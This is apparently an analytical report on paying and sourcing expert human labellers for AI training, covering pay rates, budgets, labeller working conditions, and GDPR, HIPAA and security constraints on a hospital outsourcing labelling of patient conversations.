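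Much of the public information comes from Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train and test AI models. Mercor's *Healthcare & Clinical Experts* lists $130 to $180 an hour for specialists in internal medicine, emergency medicine and cardiology. 24-MAG's *Physician Expert Network*, a copy of Mercor's standing invitation to doctors, gives $110 to $250. Doctors report similar rates. The 23 physicians who entered their rates in Mozibox's *AI Tutoring Compensation* earned $100 to $420 an hour, with a median of $170, though doctors with good rates may be more willing to share them.

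Mercor's *Explore open AI roles for lawyers* lists $55 to $135 an hour for general projects and $100 to $150 for specialists in areas such as patents and compliance. Prolific, which supplied lay people for several of the rating experiments, offers lawyers up to $150. LinkedIn's *Legal AI Trainer, $150-$200/hour* (2026) targeted senior US attorneys.

Bloomberg reported a much higher legal rate, $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, according to a summary by PYMNTS, a payments news site. That figure is the top of an advertised range, and job sites can misstate such rates. One site displayed Mercor's *Civil Rights Attorney* listing at $1,750 to $2,150 an hour, but the listing offered that amount per task. The work included building a realistic set of case notes, pleadings and emails. A five-hour task would pay $350 to $430 an hour, and a 20-hour task about $88 to $108.

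PYMNTS also reports $170 an hour for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. Emarat Al Youm's *تدريب" الذكاء الاصطناعي و"زرع المعلومات في رأسه* (2026), an Arabic newspaper report, found higher offers in business. Surge AI, one of Mercor's main competitors, advertised $300 to $500 an hour for management consultants and investment bankers, and up to $1,000 for partners in venture capital firms. Pay seems to depend more on what experts can earn elsewhere than on the harm a wrong label could do, since a wrong label on a drug dose could do more harm than one on a business plan.

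The $31 average comes from Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, based on job-site listings from early 2026. It includes some specialists, so it is too high for crowd workers. The same guide puts pay for entry-level work, such as ranking answers for general quality, at $12 to $25. Some people earn far less. Dagens PS, a Swedish business site, cites a Finnish broadcaster's report on a company that promised data labellers €26 an hour or more, while workers on LinkedIn described pay as low as €3.

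It is unclear how much Mercor pays its contractors on average. Dagens PS reported a figure of $111 an hour from Mercor's page for experts, and said that chief executive Brendan Foody had told the magazine Fast Company it was about $125. In November 2026, Mercor's home page gave an average contracted rate of $90. The $90 figure may include people in less specialised roles, but Mercor doesn't explain the difference.

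Rates also vary widely between platforms. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the median hourly rates that platforms advertised between 7 November and 4 December 2026:

| Field | Lowest platform median | Highest platform median | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 (Invisible) | $180 (Handshake AI) | 15 |
| Law | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | $141 (IXO) | 11 |
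| Finance and accounting | $18 (Volga Partners) | $180 (Surge AI) | 17 |
| Software and IT | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | $110 (IXO) | 18 |

Some of the spread arises because platforms hire in different countries and the medical row mixes nurses with physicians. But even among roles open to US residents, the medians for law, medicine and finance combined ranged from $24 to $300.

### What AI companies pay

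AI companies pay more than labellers receive, because recruiters such as Mercor keep a share for finding, checking and managing the labellers. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts the contractors' share at 60–70% of Mercor's gross revenue. At that rate, a client would pay $159 to $185 for an hour of work that earns the labeller $111.

Other figures suggest that the labellers' share may be smaller. In August 2026, Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or at least $120 million a month, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story. By November, Foody was claiming gross sales of $250 million in the latest month, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026). If payouts had not grown since August, labellers would be getting about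 half, and the same hour of work that pays a labeller $111 would cost the client more than $220. But payouts have probably grown along with sales, so Sacra's estimate could still be right.

These companies have grown very quickly. Foody said Mercor had more than 100 customers and gross revenue of $3 billion a year, though that revenue includes what it passes on to contractors. Investors valued Mercor at $20 billion in November 2026, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). NDTV puts Surge AI's valuation at about $24 billion, and says Scale AI was valued at about $29 billion when Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025.

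According to Sacra's *LinkedIn for data labelers*, AI companies moved from crowd workers to experts when they started building models for complex maths, science and other reasoning, and began hiring doctors, lawyers and people with doctorates at $50 to $100 an hour. Rubrics then created more work for experts. A computer can't check a financial analysis the way it can check whether a program runs, so AI companies pay professionals to write down what a good analysis contains.

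### A budget for 10,000 comparisons

Suppose a developer wants labels for 10,000 pairs of medical answers, from either two experts or five crowd workers per pair. The table uses Mercor's $111 for the experts and $15 for the crowd workers, and the times are assumptions:

| | Two experts per pair | Five crowd workers per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Time per label | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Hourly pay | $111 | $15 |
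| Total hours | 5,000 | 4,167 |
| Cost per label | $27.75 | $1.25 |
| Cost per pair | $55.50 | $6.25 |
| **Total** | **$555,000** | **$62,500** |

The experts cost about nine times as much per pair. The totals cover only labellers' pay. Adding Sacra's estimate of the recruiter's share raises the experts' bill to between $793,000 and $925,000. A large AI company can afford that, since Mercor's sales in one month would cover roughly 300 such projects. A hospital or university may not be able to.

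The cost depends more on the assumed time per label than on the assumed pay. The experts' labels would cost $450,000 at Mercor's lower average of $90 an hour, and $850,000 at the $170 median that physicians reported. But the attorneys in JudgmentBench needed a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison. At that speed, experts could label all the pairs for about $71,000, only slightly more than crowd workers would cost. Checking a dose against a patient's kidney function and other medicines could well take the full 15 minutes, so a developer should time a few dozen labels before setting a budget.

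Using experts for only 1,000 pairs, a tenth of the total, saves most of the cost of having them label everything. If crowd workers label every pair and experts relabel those 1,000, the total cost is $118,000. If crowd workers skip the 1,000 pairs, the cost falls to $111,750, but the developer can't compare the two groups' labels.

The gain in accuracy from this spending depends on which pairs go to the experts. Suppose the crowd's majority is wrong on 20% of pairs and the experts are always right. A random 1,000 pairs would contain about 200 of the crowd's mistakes, so the experts would correct those at a cost of about $278 each and leave 1,800 in the data. If the developer instead sends the experts 1,000 pairs on a topic where the crowd is wrong half the time, such as dosing for patients with several illnesses, they correct 500 mistakes for the same money, at $111 each.

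To find such topics, the developer could first have both groups label a random sample of perhaps 200 of the 1,000 pairs, and then choose the rest from the topics where the crowd did worst.

### How short the supply is

According to Dagens PS, Foody told Fast Company that AI companies want three to four times as many experts as Mercor can supply. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), the announcement of Mercor's latest funding, he writes that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve. Foody sells access to experts, so he benefits if customers believe experts are scarce and if experts believe they are wanted.

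Independent evidence points to growth, but none of it confirms his figure. PYMNTS reports that experts now make up 30% of Prolific's participants and that data annotator is fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing US jobs. Both facts are consistent with a shortage, but also with a market in which plenty of people are signing up.

Other evidence suggests that many experts are waiting for work. Mercor's *Medical Expert (M.D./D.O.)* invites licensed physicians to join a pool and tells them that a matching project may take from a week to several months to appear. Bianet, a Turkish news site, reports that Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants. The payout figures also suggest that many experts are short of work. If 30,000 contractors share $4 million a day, each gets about $133, which is 1.2 hours of work at $111 an hour, or just over eight hours a week. Some have other jobs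 and don't want more hours, but others have asked their supervisors for more.

Some experts can be waiting for work while a project is short of the ones it needs. A company that wants 20 kidney specialists this week may not find them in a pool full of family doctors. Foody's ratio could therefore be right for some specialties and badly wrong for others, and Mercor has not published a breakdown by specialty.

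### Why higher pay is not enough

Some specialties have few qualified people. Mercor offers $150 to $230 an hour for its *Disease-Area Clinician* role, which requires knowledge of a particular disease area, the ability to interpret clinical trials and judge whether the results would change what doctors prescribe, and either residence in the United States or good knowledge of its market. Higher pay may persuade more qualified people to apply, but it can't increase the number who qualify within the life of a project.

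Those who qualify usually have well-paid work already. The American Medical Association's *Results from the 2024 Physician Practice Information Survey* put the value of cardiologists' own work at about $241 per hour of patient care, so Mercor's $130 to $180 is between 54% and 75% of that. The survey counts only hours with patients, so hourly pay looks higher than it would if paperwork were included. The cardiologists averaged 2,265 hours a year with patients, or about 44 a week. Mercor's physician network typically asks for another 15 to 30 hours a week.

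The offer is better for other doctors, such as the physician who told Fast Company that his hourly rate at Mercor matched his medical pay. Projects may therefore attract labellers with lower-paid jobs or spare time. These labellers are not necessarily worse at the work, but they may be less likely to come from the busiest specialties.

Checking credentials also takes time. Mercor requires physicians in its pool to be board-certified, hold an active, unrestricted licence and take a short interview with an AI system. Prolific gives lawyers a 10- to 15-minute skills test and asks for verifiable experience. These checks can exclude unqualified people, but they can't ensure consistent labels, since the psychiatrists who disagreed about chatbot safety were all qualified. They may also turn away good labellers. According to Bianet, some AI interviewers assess candidates' pacing and enunciation as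 well as their answers, and rejected applicants with doctorates see no pattern in who gets work.

The work also becomes harder as models improve. AI companies often want questions that their current model gets wrong, because the model learns little from questions it already answers well. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for Surge AI, writes problems that he is convinced no model will solve for two years. Dagens PS reports that the latest ChatGPT returns the answer in half an hour. If an expert paid $111 an hour needs an hour to write each question, and the model gets only one in four wrong, each usable question costs $444.

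Demand for a particular skill can also disappear. A speech and language consultant who worked with Mercor told Emarat Al Youm that the model learned so fast from her corrections that it relied less on her expertise within weeks. The newspaper also says economists expect the need for human experts to fall as models improve, which seems to contradict Foody. But AI companies could need fewer hours from each profession and still spend more overall if they keep moving to new professions and harder questions. For experts, this means short projects and a reason to keep their other work.

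### Deadlines and cancellations

Labellers' accounts of these projects suggest that high hourly pay does not guarantee careful work. 科技迷M's (2026) report *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") draws on interviews with more than 30 people in the industry, nearly all of whom said that as a project went on, requirements grew while pay and the time allowed fell. One writer's first project at Mercor stopped two days after she started, and days later a supervisor announced that it was over. On a later project, she was given harder tasks to do in the same time for $8 an hour less.

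Mercor recorded working time to the second with monitoring software, and supervisors threatened to remove people who were too slow. One television writer switched the software off while he read the instructions and again whenever he exceeded the time limit, finishing the task unpaid. This is unfair to him, and it also misleads the developer, because the task appears in the records to fit the limit. The next project then gets the same limit or a shorter one, and anyone who budgets from these records will underestimate what careful work costs.

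Bianet describes similar problems for a communications expert at another recruiter. The client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, she received no pay for work that ran over, and the number of people on the project tripled. Her billed hours fell from 20 a week to three in her final two weeks. Team leaders rarely answered questions about faulty tasks or changes to the guidelines. This could directly damage the labels, because experts who can't find out what a criterion means will each interpret it in their own way.

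Even steady work can end suddenly. Another labeller told Bianet that Yandex, the Russian search company, paid experts less than Mercor does but gave them better support. After two years, his team of 30 learned by email that the project was over. A developer that replaces its labellers this way loses people who know the rubric and have already settled its difficult cases.

Some of these complaints have reached the courts. Bianet reports that Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included not paying for waiting time and wrongly treating workers as independent contractors.

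These accounts are good evidence that labellers work under pressure, but weaker evidence of how much that pressure lowers the quality of their labels, because none of the reports measured quality. People with bad experiences may also be more willing to talk to a journalist. A developer could measure the effect by asking two similar groups of experts to label the same answers, one with a strict time limit and one without, and then having other experts check the labels.

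### Labellers who use AI

Time pressure also gives labellers a reason to let a chatbot do the work. One retail specialist's job was to write requests that a model would fail at. According to 科技迷M, the company cut her time per task from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her request so they couldn't answer it. She then asked another chatbot whether the text looked machine-written, and had it rewrite anything that did.

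All the data companies strictly forbid this, and their employees describe filtering out AI-written text as a constant battle. That suggests the retail specialist is not the only one doing it, but it doesn't show how common the practice is. Counting the cases that companies catch would not settle the question, because it would miss the labellers who hide it best.

If a physician asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and copies its choice, the developer pays an expert's rate for a preference label that a chatbot chose. The damage could be hard to notice, because software that detects AI-written text can't help when the label is only a choice between A and B. The label may still be right, but if the developer later uses it to test an LLM judge, the judge's apparent agreement with physicians will actually be agreement with another language model.

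A developer can make it riskier for labellers to copy from AI by including answers that fool current models but not a specialist, and by asking labellers to explain some of their choices in a live call. It could also openly allow labellers to use AI, as Skywork AI did for its reward models. If labellers record when they used a model, the developer can exclude those labels from any test of LLM judges.

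## Laws and incidents that limit sending labelling work outside

Even when a developer can afford experts, the law may stop it from showing them the material. Suppose a European hospital has an assistant that answers patients' questions about their medicines. One patient with failing kidneys asked it how much of an antibiotic to take. To train the assistant on questions like his, the hospital selects 2,000 real conversations and has the assistant write two new answers to the last question in each. It needs pharmacists and kidney specialists to choose the better answer in each pair, and a labelling company offers to find them.

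The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a hospital to send labelling work outside, but it sets conditions on every step. The hospital has to meet all of them, so even an excellent contract can't make up for the lack of a lawful purpose.

### Finding a lawful purpose

Any use of personal data needs a legal ground under Article 6 of the GDPR, such as consent or a public task. Article 9 also forbids the use of health data unless an exception applies. The exception for medical care covers answering a patient's question, but it doesn't obviously cover using that question to train the next version of the assistant.

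Explicit consent is the clearest alternative. The hospital has to explain the labelling, accept refusals without penalty and let patients withdraw consent later. But the patients who agree may be healthier or more trusting than those who refuse, so the labelled conversations may not represent the assistant's users.

The hospital might instead rely on the exceptions for managing health services or for scientific research. Both usually depend on EU or national law, so the same project could be lawful in one country but not in another. The health-services exception seems to fit checking whether the assistant gives safe doses much better than it fits building a product to sell to other hospitals.

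Article 9 has no exception specific to AI, as a comparison of current and proposed rules in Mondaq's *EU Omnibus* shows, but the EU may add one. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on a package of amendments. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, the package includes an exception for using sensitive data to develop and operate AI systems, with safeguards added by the Council.

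The Council also backs a presumption that companies have a "legitimate interest" in using personal data for AI. Max Schrems, founder of the privacy group noyb, calls this a "digital expropriation" of Europeans, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. The presumption would give the hospital only a legal basis under Article 6, so the hospital would still need an exception for health data. None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament has not adopted a position. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that EU leaders aim to finish the package by the end of 2027.

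### Whether coded conversations are still personal data

The hospital could replace names and record numbers with codes and keep the key to itself. The GDPR calls this pseudonymisation. If the coded conversations were no longer personal data once the labelling company had them, most of the GDPR would not apply to the company.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a similar arrangement in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited comments from people who lost money when the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed. It passed 1,104 comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, each with a random code that only the agency could match to a name. A limited number of Deloitte staff read the comments on a secure server. Some commenters complained that nobody had told them Deloitte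 would receive their data.

The Court rejected the argument of the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, that coded data are always personal because a key exists. It held that coded data might not be personal for a recipient who can't undo the coding or identify anyone by other means, such as combining the comments with other information. But the agency held the key, so the comments were still personal data for the agency. It therefore had to name Deloitte as a possible recipient when it collected the comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify who wrote them. The Court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether Deloitte could identify anyone. The case arose under a parallel regulation for EU institutions, but the courts interpret the two laws in the same way where their principles match.

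The hospital therefore has to tell patients, before collecting their conversations, who may receive them. If last year's privacy notice didn't mention outside labellers, coding that year's conversations doesn't fix the omission.

Coding the data would not free the labelling company from the GDPR either. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, published its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. The guidelines distinguish two kinds of recipient. If a company handles data on someone else's behalf, the data are personal for the company whenever they are personal for its client. If a recipient decides for itself why and how to use the data, only its own ability to identify people counts. One of the EDPB's examples of the second kind is an independent research institute that receives extracts from a hospital's patient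 records, follows no instructions from the hospital and never returns the data.

A labelling company follows the hospital's instructions and sends back labels that the hospital matches to the original conversations. Giving the company more independence might take the data outside the GDPR, but the hospital would then have less control over the conversations, because the company could decide for itself what else to do with them.

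The EDPB's guidance is still a draft, and the Council's package would add a new article on when coded data count as personal data. Lewis Silkin's lawyers expect the article to follow the ruling and the draft guidance. Noyb expects the article to put user IDs and similar codes outside the GDPR in most cases.

Conversations are also harder to anonymise than tables. A patient may mention that he was the last lighthouse keeper on a certain island, which could identify him even after his name is removed. The EDPB's draft tests check whether anyone could isolate one person's record, link it with other data or infer something about a person. Data that fail a test need further analysis but may still be anonymous.

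The Court treats identification as unlikely if the law prohibits it or if it would take disproportionate effort. A labelling company's contractual promise not to try to identify anyone "does not carry the same weight" as a legal ban, according to the law firm note *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Draft Guidelines* (Van Bael & Bellis, 2026).

### The contract with the labelling company

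Under Article 28, the hospital may hire only a company that can guarantee adequate protection, and the two must have a written contract. The company must follow the hospital's documented instructions, keep the data secure, bind everyone who sees the data to confidentiality and allow audits. It also needs the hospital's written authorisation before it hires subcontractors.

A labelling company's subcontractors are easy to overlook. The company may recruit kidney specialists through one outside platform, run its labelling software on another company's servers and check the specialists' written reasons with a third company's chatbot. Each of these could receive parts of a patient's conversation. A hospital that has given general approval for subcontractors has a right to be told about new ones and to object, but it needs to read the notices to use that right.

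The contract should also forbid the labelling company from reusing the conversations. If the company trained its own model on them or offered the labels to another client, it would be responsible for that use in its own right under the GDPR. It would then need its own legal ground and its own exception to the ban on processing health data, and both would be hard to find.

Some organisations are stricter than the law. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020) draws on a workshop with more than 30 experienced project managers at Bloomberg, the financial data company. It recommends crowd workers for public data and accepts vendors under confidentiality agreements for some private data. For data that identify people or that the law restricts, it calls full-time employees the only option. The GDPR allows vendors in such cases, so this is company practice,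 not law. A hospital's lawyers may well reach the same conclusion, because refusing a project is safer for them than approving one.

### Sending the data abroad

The GDPR also restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area. This rule applies even if the conversations stay on the hospital's own server, because European regulators count remote viewing by a company in one of those countries as a transfer.

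The hospital can most easily send data to a country whose data protection the European Commission has recognised as adequate, such as Switzerland or Japan. In 2023, the Commission also recognised US companies that sign up to a set of privacy commitments. For most other destinations, the hospital can use the Commission's standard contract clauses, but it must first check whether local law would undermine them, for instance by giving the security services easy access to the data. Patients can also consent to a transfer after the hospital explains the risks, but regulators treat this as an exception rather than a basis for routine work.

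A labelling company may advertise specialists in 50 countries, but a hospital may be able to use those in only a few. The hospital needs to know where each labeller will be working, as well as where the company has its office.

The United States restricts transfers for a different reason. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 is meant to keep large collections of Americans' sensitive data away from six countries, including China and Russia, and from people and companies under their control. For health data, the rule applies when a year's dealings with the same foreign party cover more than 10,000 Americans. It forbids selling such data to those countries but allows vendor and employment contracts that give access to the data if the US party meets federal security requirements.

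This would rarely affect a European hospital, because most of its patients are not American. An American hospital group could exceed the threshold if it used a labelling company with staff in China. The rule applies even to anonymised and encrypted data, so coding the data would not exempt it.

### Who can open the files

The GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, and the hospital has to judge what level of security is appropriate at a company that gives thousands of freelancers access to its systems. The breach at the recruiter Mercor shows how indirect an attack can be.

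In March 2026, attackers tampered with LiteLLM, a free tool that developers use to connect their software to AI models. TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages* reports that two malicious versions appeared on 24 March after someone took over a maintainer's account. LiteLLM's developers thought the attack had probably started with Trivy, a security scanner they used on their own software. Mercor was therefore exposed through its supplier's supplier, which a hospital checking Mercor's own security might never have examined.

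At first, it was unclear what the attackers had taken. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes, according to SecurityWeek's *Mercor Hit by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*. Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor* says the samples the group posted contained material that referred to Slack messages, ticketing data and two videos that supposedly showed contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor confirmed the incident but would not say whether anyone had accessed or misused customers' or contractors' data.

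Mercor (2026) published its findings on 25 June, after an investigation with outside specialists. It said that a "very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, but did not say how many. Even one in a thousand would be almost 5,000 people. The company also said that it had no evidence of fraudulent use and that no employee data were involved.

Mercor also said that the effect on customer information was very limited because many customers have experts work on the customers' own platforms. This is the company's own account, but the reasoning is sound and useful to the hospital, because conversations that never reach the labelling company's systems can't leak from them. Someone who steals a labeller's password could still get into the hospital's system, so the hospital would need to limit what each account can open.

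Accounts conflict on how Mercor's customers reacted to the breach. Mint cites a WIRED report that Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. In June, Mercor said that all frontier labs had increased their work with it. Two weeks later, The Next Web ran Dina (2026), *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, under a headline saying that the breach had "cost it Meta". Mercor's statement and the headline can both be right only if Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab.

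Data can also become public without an attack. In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI had kept thousands of pages of project material in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. The documents included confidential instructions for work on Google's and xAI's chatbots, as well as contractors' private email addresses and notes on their performance. Scale AI said it was investigating and turned off public sharing. The report did not show that anyone had misused the documents.

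The hospital can prevent much of this with ordinary precautions. Each labeller gets a personal account with two-step login and sees one conversation at a time, without a download button. The hospital logs who opened what and closes each account when the work ends. The labelling guide needs the same protection, because its examples often come from real conversations.

### When the labelling company has other interests

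Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in the same month as the Business Insider report. Reuters then reported that Google, Scale AI's largest customer, planned to leave, although it had expected to pay Scale AI about $200 million that year. OpenAI also ended its work with Scale AI but said it had begun to do so before the deal.

The customers were worried about what Meta might learn, rather than about a known leak. The prompts a company sends for labelling show what its model does badly, and the instructions show how the company hopes to fix that. Scale AI said it would continue to protect customers' data. Customers had little way to verify this, but they could remove the risk by taking their work elsewhere.

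A hospital has fewer commercial secrets, but its labelling company may also work for a drug manufacturer or an insurer, and either could learn something from what patients ask about side effects. The contract can require the company to keep its teams for different clients separate, and let the hospital stop work and recover its data if the company changes owners.

### Getting the data deleted

When the project ends, Article 28 lets the hospital choose whether the company returns or deletes the data. The company can easily delete the original 2,000 files, but copies may remain in backups, and labellers may have quoted patients in their written reasons.

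It is best to delete conversations as the work proceeds rather than leave deletion to the end. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, November 2026) reported that the labelling company Sama had told creditors it was winding down and liquidating its assets. A company in that position may have few staff left to search old backups. A contract that requires deletion after each batch of 100 conversations leaves less data to recover when something goes wrong.

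If a patient withdraws consent after the hospital has trained its own reward model, the hospital can delete his conversation but can't easily remove its influence on the model. The EDPB said in a 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, because some models reveal parts of their training data. Before patients agree, a hospital that relies on consent should therefore tell them what deletion can and can't achieve.

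### The same project in an American hospital

The US health privacy law, HIPAA, would make parts of the project easier. An American hospital may use patients' records without their permission for "health care operations", which include assessing and improving the quality of its care. It may share the records for this purpose with an outside company, called a business associate, under a contract that limits how the company uses them and requires it to return or destroy them at the end if feasible. The hospital should share no more than the work requires. As in Europe, building a product for sale would be harder to fit within the permitted purpose.

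HIPAA also has a checklist for de-identification, which the GDPR lacks. The hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, most locations smaller than a state, dates other than years, and ages over 89. If the hospital has no actual knowledge that the remaining text could identify someone, HIPAA no longer protects it, and the hospital can send it to any labeller that other laws allow.

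Removing the dates can make the dosing question impossible to answer, because a pharmacist needs to know whether the kidney test came two days or two months before the prescription. The hospital could keep the intervals by moving all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days. It would then need to use HIPAA's other method, in which a qualified expert determines that the risk of identification is very small.

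A conversation can meet HIPAA's checklist for de-identifying health data and still be personal data in Europe, because the person may remain recognisable after all 18 kinds of identifier are removed. De-identified records also count towards the US Justice Department's threshold for bulk data.

### Professional secrets, trade secrets and controlled technology

Doctors and lawyers have duties of secrecy that are separate from data-protection law. In Germany, it is a crime for them to reveal a patient's or client's secret without authority. Since 2017, German law has allowed them to share such secrets with outside service providers where the service requires it, as long as they bind the providers to secrecy. Hosting a law firm's email clearly meets that test, but improving a chatbot may not. According to a 2024 American Bar Association opinion, American lawyers need a client's informed consent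 before putting confidential information into an AI tool that learns from what users enter. A law firm that wants real client files labelled should expect a standard at least as strict.

Trade secrets lose their legal protection if the owner doesn't take reasonable steps to keep them secret. A company can show them to labellers under a confidentiality agreement, but putting them on an open crowd platform could expose them and end that protection.

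In January 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI and the recruiter Handshake AI were asking contractors to upload real work from past and current jobs, such as presentations and spreadsheets, to help test AI agents. Contractors were told to remove confidential and personal information first. An intellectual property lawyer told WIRED that the practice was risky because it relied on contractors to decide what was confidential. OpenAI declined to comment. WIRED did not establish that any contractor had handed over a trade secret.

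Export controls can exclude labellers by nationality. Under US rules, showing controlled technical data to a foreign citizen can count as an export even if both people are in the United States. Published research is generally exempt, and a licence can permit other disclosures. The qualified labellers for answers about a controlled missile component may therefore be limited to US citizens and permanent residents who already work in the defence industry.

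### Five ways to keep the data inside

The hospital can avoid some of these problems by bringing labellers to the data or by changing what they see. Each option gives up some expertise or some realism:

| Option | Who can judge | How realistic the material is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital staff | The hospital's own specialists | Original conversations, with records where the law allows | Few people with little time |
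| Secure environment | Staff and approved outside specialists | Original conversations | Vetting, contracts and transfer rules still apply |
| De-identified text | Potentially a much larger pool | Close to the original, with gaps | Missed identifiers and lost medical detail |
| Invented cases | Almost any expert | Depends on the author | Authors may leave out what real patients do |
| LLM judge on the hospital's machines | No person, apart from those who check it | Original conversations | Needs expert labels to test it |

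A hospital's own pharmacist may be able to look up last week's kidney test in the patient's record instead of guessing the result, which an outside labeller normally cannot do. But pharmacists at one hospital may make the same mistakes, because they follow the same local guidelines. A hospital that uses its own staff also still needs a lawful purpose, because training an AI model is a new use of the data whoever does the labelling.

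In a secure environment, outside specialists log in to a system that the hospital controls and read the conversations there. Deloitte read the comments from Banco Popular's shareholders and creditors in a similar way. A secure environment prevents most copying, but a labeller working at home can still photograph the screen. The European Health Data Space, a 2025 EU law, will require such environments for approved secondary uses of health data, which include training and testing algorithms. Most of those rules apply from 2029, and users will be able to export only results without personal data.

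De-identifying the text could open the work to more people, but it takes work. If the 2,000 conversations contain five identifiers each and software finds 98% of them, it would miss 200, so up to one conversation in ten could still identify the patient. Someone with permission to see the originals has to look for the missed identifiers. At three minutes per conversation, that takes 100 hours, though a trained clerk could do it instead of a kidney specialist. Software also removes too much. It may mistake the "Parkinson" in "Parkinson's disease" for a surname and remove it, and a pharmacist then can't see that one of the recommended drugs would be dangerous.

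Invented cases avoid most of the privacy problem and can go to the widest range of experts. The psychiatrists who disagreed about chatbot safety, for example, rated answers to invented messages. But experts tend to write the question they would like to receive. They have a patient mention his kidney function in the first sentence, for instance, when a real patient would mention it at the end or not at all. A clinician with access to the real conversations could note how patients phrase things and what they forget, then write new cases that match. The clinician also has to change the facts, because changing only the name would still disclose a real patient's story.

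A language model that runs on the hospital's own machines can judge every conversation without sending any of them out. It may be less capable than the best commercial models. LLM judges have also been too lenient towards medical answers when information was missing, as it often is in real conversations. Good results on invented cases would not show that the model handles missing information well, so specialists with access to the original conversations need to check a sample of its labels.

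### Why confidentiality makes experts scarcer

With two experts per conversation and 15 minutes per label, the hospital needs 1,000 hours of work. A labelling company that could send the conversations to 50 specialists, each working ten hours a week, would finish in two weeks. Suppose only four of the hospital's kidney specialists and pharmacists have the right knowledge and permission, and each can spare two hours a week. They would need 125 weeks. By then the assistant would probably have changed so much that the first labels were out of date.

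The people with permission to see the conversations have it because they treat such patients, so every hour they spend labelling comes out of patient care or their free time. Labelling for 1,000 hours takes as much time as 2,000 half-hour clinic appointments. Higher pay could attract outside specialists with spare time, but they still wouldn't have permission to see the data. Law firms have the same problem, because the lawyers who may read a client's file are usually the ones working on that client's case.

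Giving ten outside specialists access to a secure environment for five hours a week each would cut the time to 20 weeks, or about 17 if the hospital's own four specialists also worked. But each outsider would have to be vetted, trained and added to the contract, and a busy specialist may not think a few hours of paid work are worth the paperwork.

When privacy rules out a large workforce, Tseng and colleagues suggest a longer timeline or a smaller set of labels. They also recommend splitting complicated work so that experts do only the parts that need them. The hospital's own four specialists could label 200 of the real conversations, which would take 100 hours, or about 12 weeks. Meanwhile, outside experts could label thousands of invented cases for training. The 200 real conversations would be most useful for testing whether a model trained on invented patients also gives safe answers to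 real ones.
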